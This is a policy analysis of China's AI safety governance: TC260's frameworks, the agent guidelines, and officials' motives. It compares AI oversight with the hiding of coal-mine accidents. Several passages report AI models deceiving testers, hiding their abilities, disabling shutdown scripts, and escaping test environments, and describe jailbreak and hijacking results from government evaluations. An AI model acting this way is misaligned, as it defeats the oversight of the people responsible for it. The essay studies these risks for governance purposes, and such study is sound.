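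The third framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. TC260 also describes models that deceived their testers, hid their abilities, disabled the script meant to shut them down, or broke out of a test and into real outside systems. It cites industry reports for these cases but doesn't name a developer. The cases closely match incidents that American companies and researchers had made public, which gives some support to the earlier suggestion that foreign disclosures help Chinese leaders understand AI risk.

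The order of events suggests that the warning went from experts to the leadership. TC260's experts wrote about AI competing with humans for control nearly two years before Xi spoke about it in public. Xi's words have since influenced the guidance in turn, as one principle in the third framework repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from his Shanghai speech about keeping AI under human control. If a ruler's fear for his own position had prompted the warning, we might expect him to have raised the danger first. He could have done so in private, but the public record looks more like experts persuading a leadership that was willing to listen.

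### Who must do what

The table lists the main documents and whether companies have to follow them.

| Document | Whom it addresses | Main demands | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Companies serving the public in China | Politically acceptable output, security assessments | Yes |
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Mainly companies | Countermeasures for each listed risk | No |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Companies that generate or distribute AI content | Labels on AI-generated content | Yes |
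| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Developers and regulators of each industry | Risk grading, human final decisions, circuit breakers | No |
| Agent guidelines (May 2026) | Developers of AI agents | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Guidelines, with a mandatory standard in preparation |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Developers, providers, users and government | Safety measures from design to retirement, special controls for agents | No |

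The three frameworks are therefore advice, but in China advice can carry some force before it becomes law. In a CCTV interview, *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the third framework a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. A company that ignored it would be taking a risk, even though the framework contains no penalties. Advice can also become law quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and those on labelling AI-generated content are now in force.

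The planned standard for agents matters most for controllability. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says in the Channel NewsAsia article that it would be the world's first mandatory standard of its kind. The May guidelines already list "operational loss of control" as a risk. If the standard makes developers prove that they can stop a misbehaving agent, China will have a binding rule against at least a small loss of control. If it only requires them to keep records and obtain permissions, it will do much more against careless users than against a system that evades its operators.

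The third framework gives some idea of what the standard might contain. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean analysis, TC260 wants every agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person would have to approve dangerous actions, and an operator retiring an agent would have to cancel its credentials and stop any processes still running. The analysis compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. These measures would help against both hijacked and faulty agents, as long as the agents could not get around them.

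Developers would mostly check themselves. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a combination of self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledges that China still lacks regular professional testing of how well models' safety guardrails work. Without such tests, a regulator would struggle to enforce a rule on loss of control even if one existed.

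### Why Beijing talks about control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to superintelligence, gives the most hopeful reading of China's position. Its memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), cites Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that everyone ignores. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

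Zhang's statement is the most useful in the collection because he made it long before Chinese models approached the frontier and before American companies called for a slowdown. Beijing therefore cannot have invented the concern in response to either. But the memo's most alarming quotations come from scientists. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke of human extinction, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, warned of existential risks. The politicians mostly ask for global rules. Their statements are good evidence that China would join talks and perhaps sign an agreement, but much weaker evidence that it would make sacrifices before others did.

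Arcesati, however, thinks Xi's phrase probably refers to AI systems that malfunction or misbehave. She finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry, as many Western researchers do, about AI with aims of its own. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power. Officials also use the word "control" for censorship and for independence from foreign technology.

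The third framework combines all these meanings. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk in the same chapter as models that resist shutdown. OhmyNews adds that the framework covers threats to the state's ideology, and that its principles for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides. OhmyNews concludes that for China, AI risk means technology escaping the order of the state and society. This overstates the case for the document as a whole, since a model that disables its shutdown script is dangerous under any political system, but it is a fair reason not to count every Chinese safety measure as a measure against loss of control.

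Other specialists in the DigiChina discussion emphasise foreign policy. In his speech, Xi celebrated a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Beijing is recruiting friends outside the West. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group says that when Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she says, China has to take their safety seriously to be a credible global leader.

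Lu points out that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their speeches. The published texts fit her account. Risk is the fifth of six topics in the Politburo summary of April 2025, but the second of four points in the Shanghai speech, after openness and innovation. The audiences were different, though, and a speaker at a conference on AI governance would naturally emphasize safety more. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Schaefer expects the change to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish.

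Sheehan and Singer think the second framework was written mainly for Chinese readers. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and the first framework had already led to Chinese standards. If they are right, diplomacy explains the speeches better than it explains the frameworks. The CAC may also have a bureaucratic motive. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the agency uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy, which would give it a reason to find new dangers each year whatever the ruler believes.

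### Answering the American calls for a slowdown

When the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Chinese state newspapers treated the proposal as a trick. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that writes its rules before drawing up the guest list. Global Times described a "Cold War playbook", but argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

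Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering" on 14 September. The next day, asked about the same American warnings, he said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. The two answers are compatible, because a government can believe AI is dangerous and still refuse to join a general pause that would preserve its rival's lead.

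The third framework came out on the day of Guo's first answer, two days after Anthropic's chief executive published his call to slow down. It is very unlikely to be a reply to that call, because TC260 has released a new version every September since 2024, and about 130 pages in two languages would take longer than two days to write.

The two governments have since begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share practices for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Both steps could reduce the danger, and neither would require China to give up much capability.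 In the same week, the US tightened its restrictions on chips for China, which will not have made China more willing to slow down.

### The demand for speed

In its third framework, TC260 calls AI innovation the "first task" and risk prevention the starting point and final purpose of governance. This wording leaves unclear which should take priority when the two conflict. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both its statements and its actions.

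The government's AI Plus programme of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Agents are the systems that worry TC260 most. If China meets the target, it will depend on them long before anyone has much experience of a mandatory safety standard. An off switch is less useful when hospitals, factories and ministries cannot do without the system, so rapid adoption could make China's AI harder to control even if each system became somewhat safer.

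Open-weight release is even harder to reconcile with a fear of losing control. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download, alter and run the model, and Beijing cannot recall it. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders cannot inspect them. Xi nevertheless encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech. Schaefer sees a once-in-a-generation opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology.

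A ruler who expected an AI takeover might still allow these releases for now if he thought today's models were too weak to threaten him. China's advisers seem to hold a similar view. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. In the rule for comparing incentives, this would make *b* low for now. Opinion may be changing, since a government research academy added deception and loss of control to its tests of AI models in February 2026 (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

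Arcesati mentions media reports that China may also limit foreign access to its open models, but she cannot tell whether the reason is a fear of dangerous AI or of losing valuable technology. The details of any limits would help show which, because officials worried about leaks would stop only foreigners from downloading the best models, while officials worried about losing control of AI would also restrict the most dangerous models within China.

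### Whether Xi fears for himself

In his published remarks on AI, Xi talks about humanity and never cites his own survival as a reason to control AI. Sheehan and Singer come closest to suggesting that motive when they write that one of the Party's fears is that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". This is their interpretation, and it concerns the Party more than its leader.

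We would not expect a ruler to discuss such a fear in public, so Xi's silence is weak evidence that he lacks it. But he has discussed threats to the Party's survival with officials. In an internal speech in December 2012 that later leaked, he asked why the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. No comparable text about AI has become public.

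The leadership's actions could reveal more than its speeches. Ordinary regulation mostly protects the public from products already on sale. A ruler who feared for himself would be at least as concerned about powerful models inside laboratories before release, and about the systems used by his own guards, generals and personnel officials. He would want the Party's centre to be able to shut down a laboratory without interference from the company or a local government. He would also keep his restrictions even if an American competitor moved ahead. He might keep some of these measures secret, and several of them would do more to make AI obedient to him than to make it broadly safe.

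Xi's own safety and the country's are hardest to separate in military AI. In November 2024 Xi agreed with Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent says that Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. A commander-in-chief who worries about coups would want such a rule, and so would any government afraid of an accidental war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in the same article that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than their enemies. Human involvement would limit that speed advantage only if the humans had time to disagree with the AI.

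The speeches are weak evidence of whether Xi fears losing power to AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance that he does is 50% before we consider the Shanghai speech. A ruler with this fear would have given the speech 90% of the time, and one without it 60%, because the speech wins friends and has few downsides. The speech therefore raises the chance that Xi is afraid to 60%. Suppose also that a ruler with this fear would by now have halted his country's riskiest projects 30% of the time, and one without it 3%. China has announced no halt, which lowers the chance to 52%, near the original 50%. A halt would have raised it to about 94%.

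The best evidence that Beijing will slow AI for the sake of control is still its delay of chatbot releases in 2023. The delay lasted months, held back products that companies wanted to sell, and came before any disaster. But it is also evidence about censorship, and it delayed only the release of models, which firms could keep developing. If the agent standard similarly delays systems that no one can reliably stop, the case for Tegmark's view of China will be much stronger.

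### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

Other autocrats have less influence over how AI is built. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia's models have fallen well behind those of the United States and China. His 2023 complaint that Western models ignored Russian culture was about political and national control. At the end of 2024 he ordered his government and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to work more closely with China on AI. The Russian technology company Yandex built one of its 2025 models on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

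The Gulf monarchies have more money and better access to American chips. The United Arab Emirates has trained its own models since 2023, although one of its best-known, K2 Think, was also built on Qwen. In November 2025 the United States approved sales of advanced chips to state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Xi has since offered the League of Arab States a centre for AI applications, so Gulf rulers can use an offer from either China or the United States to seek better terms from the other.

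A ruler's control over foreign AI depends on which model he uses. If he rents an American model, he cannot examine its workings or decide how its developer trains it, and the US government can cut off his access. If he runs a Chinese open model on his own computers, he can retrain it or switch it off, but he has to find its faults himself. He may have as much to lose as any other dictator, but spending more on control would do little to change models that American or Chinese developers have already trained.

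## Whether agencies and companies carry out the ruler's wish

A ruler whose country trains its own models still depends on other people to make them controllable. He can order a laboratory to be careful and fund the work, but afterwards he mostly sees new models and reports of accidents. He can't see how thoroughly the engineers tested a model before they released it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent (here an official or a company, not an AI system) whose effort he can't observe. If the ruler rewards progress and punishes the accidents he hears about, officials and companies gain by delivering progress and hiding accidents.

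The control programme from the earlier example costs 10 and is worth 20 to the ruler if it cuts the risk from 5% to 3%. Suppose the laboratory quietly spends half the money on faster training, so the risk falls only to 4%. The programme is then worth only 10, the same as its cost. The ruler is unlikely to find out, because the chance that nothing goes wrong is still 96%, compared with 97% if the laboratory had done the work properly.

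### Death ceilings

The best measurements of this problem come from industrial safety in China, where workplace accidents killed more than 83,000 people in 2009. In 2004 the central government began setting each province a yearly limit on accidental deaths, called a death ceiling. Exceeding it hurt officials' chances of promotion.

The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared reported deaths with these limits in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). In each category of accident, far fewer provinces reported totals just above the ceiling than at or just below it. Better safety alone would not produce this pattern. Accidents are partly luck, so if a province takes sensible precautions and expects 100 deaths a year, with a ceiling of 100, it should have 96 to 100 deaths about 20% of the time and 101 to 105 about 19% of the time. If provinces like this rarely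 report 101 to 105, officials are probably adjusting the figures. They could also be closing dangerous mines in December as the count nears the limit, so the pattern is better evidence that officials tried to stay within the ceiling than of how often they lied.

The programme probably also saved lives. Deaths fell more in provinces that also tied city officials' promotion to safety. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who gives safety inspectors incentives should expect both safer workplaces and manipulated figures.

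Rewarding reported results can also promote the wrong people. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, found that Chinese mayors who reported better results in enforcing the one-child policy were more likely to be promoted. When enforcement was judged by a measure the mayors could not manipulate, it did not predict promotion. If Beijing promoted officials for reporting few AI incidents, it might likewise promote those who left incidents unreported.

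### Connected companies and friendly officials

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) covers listed Chinese firms in industries such as construction, chemicals and coal between 2008 and 2013. It counts a firm as connected if one of its top executives had held a senior government post. Connected firms had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other firms. Connected firms were also larger and more often state-owned. But among firms that gained or lost a connected executive during the period, the death rate was still about twice as high in the years when they had one.

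Inspectors seem to have left connected firms alone until somebody died. Among firms whose connections changed, the press reported major safety violations in none of the connected years without deaths, compared with 4.6% of the unconnected years without deaths. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16% for both. The difference in years without deaths rests on few cases and would arise by chance about one time in nine. But regulators also fined these firms for pollution less often when they were connected, in 7% of years compared with 17%.

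Fisman and Wang explain this with a model of an inspector's choice. If he leaves a careless firm alone and workers die there, his career suffers. Suppose the chance of a fatal accident is *p* in each of two periods, and an accident would cost him *D*. His expected loss from staying away is

p × (2 − p) × D

and he inspects only if this is more than an inspection would cost him. With *p* at 10% and *D* at 100, the expected loss is 19. He will inspect an ordinary firm at a cost of 5, but not a firm whose boss could make trouble for him, at a cost of 25. If a new promotion rule doubles *D*, the expected loss rises to 38 and he inspects both. The data fit this fairly well. Where provinces made promotion depend on safety targets, death rates fell mainly at connected firms. Pollution fines at those firms fell as well, which suggests that they started using their influence to save money on pollution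 instead.

The same calculation is discouraging for AI. If a careless laboratory has only a 1% chance of a serious accident in each period, the inspector's expected loss is about 2, and he doesn't inspect even the ordinary laboratory. The ruler would have to raise *D* from 100 to about 1,260 to get him to inspect the well-connected one. A dictator can threaten worse punishments than a missed promotion, but an inspector who expects to move to another post before an accident happens may take the chance.

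Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, modeled how local officials and mines collude against the central government. A mine can use a safe method or, with a local official's permission, a cheaper and more dangerous one. The central government sees how much coal the mine produces but not which method it uses, so the mine and the official can share the savings. A bribe is profitable only if the safe method costs at least twice as much as the dangerous one, and the gap must be larger if the two sides find it hard to trust each other. By this reasoning, the more safety adds to the cost of AI, the more developers could offer an official to ignore unsafe practices.

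In 1998 China's central government handed its most important state coal mines to the provinces, and in 2001 it took back safety supervision. Using data on 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005, Jia and Nie found that deaths per tonne of coal rose under provincial control by about half of their average level. Under provincial control, the death rate was also about twice as high where the vice-governor responsible for safety was a native of the province, who presumably had more friends in local industry. His birthplace made no clear difference while Beijing was in charge. These estimates are imprecise because they cover only 22 provinces, and the effect of birthplace is borderline significant under a stricter test. The published version, Jia and Nie (2017), reports the same pattern.

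When a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan county in 2001, local officials helped the mine's owner cover it up. The head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years. Jia and Nie also found lower death rates where more newspapers circulated. They call this finding very preliminary, but it suggests that even a state-run press can help a central government monitor its officials.

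### Counting AI incidents

AI incidents are much easier to hide than deaths. Miners have families who will ask where they are, and a death is hard to dispute. If an AI agent leaves its test environment, copies some files and stops, perhaps three engineers will know. They could honestly disagree about whether it was a loss of control, an ordinary bug or a badly designed test. A ceiling on AI incidents would encourage developers to settle such disagreements in their own favour. It might also encourage laboratories to test less so that they find fewer incidents to report.

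Local governments could be as unreliable with AI as they were with coal. Chinese cities compete for AI companies and sometimes own stakes in them. In 2025, state funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a leading developer also known as Z.ai. But Beijing would have far fewer places to inspect. China had thousands of coal mines, but only a dozen or so of its companies can train advanced models, which requires large data centres. A competent central team could visit all of them every month.

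### What Chinese developers do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to test models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about safety. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025. With Concordia AI, it published a framework that sets "red lines" models should not cross and covers several risks, including loss of control.

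The Future of Life Institute, the think tank that Tegmark leads, has outside experts grade AI developers. In its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), DeepSeek and Alibaba received an F for their safety frameworks, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Chinese companies also had the lowest overall grades, according to The Independent. But on existential safety, the category that matters most here, the three leading companies each received a D, and the other five, which included the American companies Meta and xAI as well as the Chinese companies, all failed.

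These grades partly measure how much a company publishes. The institute acknowledged in its summer 2025 edition that it was judging Chinese firms by norms, such as voluntary self-governance, that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the summer 2026 grades also rested largely on public documents, and that existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did xAI or the French company Mistral. A Chinese developer might also share test results with its regulator without publishing them.

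Outsiders can also test models directly, without relying on what a company chooses to publish. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI may be biased, since the US government wants American models to win, but the differences are large. They are evidence of weak protection against misuse and hijacking, but only indirect evidence of how hard the model would be to stop.

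CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published their findings in July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Frontier Security, an American company, reported that the model had got past a British test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Foreigners could study K3 because Moonshot had made it publicly available. When a Chinese company keeps a model to itself, they can't, and the ruler has to rely mainly on the company and his own inspectors. He has some independent help within China from Concordia AI, which monitors Chinese and foreign models for risks that include loss of control.

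### Rules that officials can check

Chinese regulators have been more effective at controlling what chatbots say, partly because an official can check this by typing in a question and reading the answer. In 2024 TC260 told companies to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and to make sure the models refused at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of forbidden ones. No list of questions can establish whether a model would evade its operators if it had the chance.

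The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents also cover what systems do, which is harder to check. They carry no penalties, so until the planned mandatory standard is ready, enforcement depends on older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The CAC leads enforcement, while the police and industry regulators handle cases in their own areas. The CAC's provincial offices do much of the daily work, and they answer to provincial Party leaders as well as to Beijing. The provincial leaders may also want their local AI company to succeed, as provincial governors wanted their mines to.

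Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious network incidents to the authorities, in most cases within four hours. Seriousness is judged by thresholds such as the size of the financial loss, and the company makes the first estimate. It may therefore be tempted to underreport, like an official whose province is close to its death ceiling. If an AI agent escaped from a test but did no damage, the incident might fall below every threshold, even though it could give regulators a very useful warning. The rules do penalise concealment, and they allow leniency for companies that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly.

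### Police and generals as customers

China's rules on generative AI don't cover systems built only for the police or the army, so the safety of those systems depends largely on what the buyers ask for. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman studied Chinese government purchases of facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after episodes of unrest, and the purchases made later unrest less likely. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both government and commercial customers. The study did not examine whether the buyers asked for safeguards, but companies could clearly benefit from selling the government better surveillance.

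For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read 59 Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts, many of whom doubted that AI was trustworthy enough to use in war. Their doubts help only if the people who buy the systems act on them. In 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, who had run the armed forces' equipment-buying department from 2017 to 2022, for bribery. Bloomberg reported that year that, according to American intelligence, corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. If that is true, officers deceived Xi about weapons his own security depends on. An inspector can find water in a missile by opening it, but even an honest inspector might miss a fault in an AI system.

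### Whether fear produces care

An autocrat can reply that severe enough punishment will deter anyone from deceiving him. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to start. The following April they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that it was investigating the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after Didi listed in New York, and soon ordered app stores to remove its app. An American regulator would have needed months or years in court to do the same.

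Provinces have used similar powers for safety. China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights group in Hong Kong, described how Shanxi used "administrative force" to merge its coal mines, partly to make them safer and partly to reduce officials' opportunities for corruption. The group thought mergers would not be enough while officials and mine owners colluded. But China's officially recorded coal-mining deaths fell from about 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 250 in 2020. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it almost certain that safety improved remarkably. He attributes part of the improvement to economic development and changes in the labour market, but treats the state's commitment as central.

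China's coal industry is therefore good evidence that an autocracy can force companies to become safer when its leaders insist. It is less reassuring about AI, because the improvement took many years and followed tens of thousands of deaths, and because each disaster gave Beijing another chance to learn which officials had been lying.

Harsher punishment makes a company more careful only if hiding an accident is hard. Suppose a precaution costs a company 1 and cuts its chance of an accident from 5% to 3%. After an accident, the company can either report it and pay a penalty, or pay to hide it, which always works. The table shows what the company would choose.

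| Penalty for a reported accident | If hiding costs 30 | If hiding costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Careless, reports accidents | Careless, reports accidents |
| 55 | Careless, hides accidents | Careful, reports accidents |
| 500 | Careless, hides accidents | Careful, hides accidents |

Because the company can hide an accident, an accident never costs it more than hiding does. If hiding costs 30, the precaution saves the company at most 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, which is less than the precaution costs, so no penalty will make it careful. If hiding costs 60, a penalty of 55 makes it both careful and honest. With a penalty of 500, it would be no more careful but would stop reporting accidents, so other developers couldn't learn from them. The ruler would do better to make hiding harder, for example with surprise inspections and protection for employees who report faults. He could do this in a small number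 of laboratories, but he would have to reward people for bringing him bad news.

The campaign against technology companies doesn't settle whether Xi's power leads agencies and companies to take care or to hide problems, because it mostly concerned matters that regulators could observe, such as market power and foreign listings. Companies responded with equally visible gestures, such as Alibaba's promise of 100 billion yuan for Xi's "common prosperity" programme. But the CAC can investigate a company thoroughly when it wants to. It spent a year examining Didi's handling of data and then fined the company about 8 billion yuan.

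The threat of closure is also weaker for the most advanced AI companies. Beijing could make an example of one ride-hailing company without much harm to China's power, but closing one of the few developers able to compete with American ones would damage China's position in the AI race, and the developer's managers know this.

### The same gap in democracies and boardrooms

Elected governments also set targets that give officials a reason to cheat. The US Department of Veterans Affairs told its hospitals to see patients within 14 days and considered waiting times when judging managers. In Phoenix, about 1,700 veterans were waiting for care but were not on the official list. The deception came out in 2014 after a retired doctor spoke to journalists. The department's inspector general confirmed it, and the secretary of veterans affairs resigned.

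American mining companies have also deceived inspectors. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, investigators found that the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had kept two sets of safety records. The company's former chief executive later served a year in prison.

Mines in democracies have nevertheless been far safer than China's. Jia and Nie's figures show that China produced 2.2 times as much coal as the United States in 2007 and had more than 100 times as many mining deaths. American mines had better machinery, which probably explains much of the gap, but wealth can't explain why India's mines were also safer. In 2001 the head of China's safety bureaucracy put the country's coal-mining death rate at 15 times India's. The press and the courts make accidents harder to hide, but they can't explain the whole difference, because India also digs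 more of its coal from the surface, where mining is less dangerous.

A company's directors face the same problem as a ruler, since they see launch dates and revenue but not the engineers' test results. After the two 737 Max crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in 2021, partly because the shareholders claimed that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, has said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

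AI companies still have shorter lines of communication than governments. A chief executive can ask the engineer who ran a test how it went, whereas a ruler usually hears about it through several layers of managers and officials.
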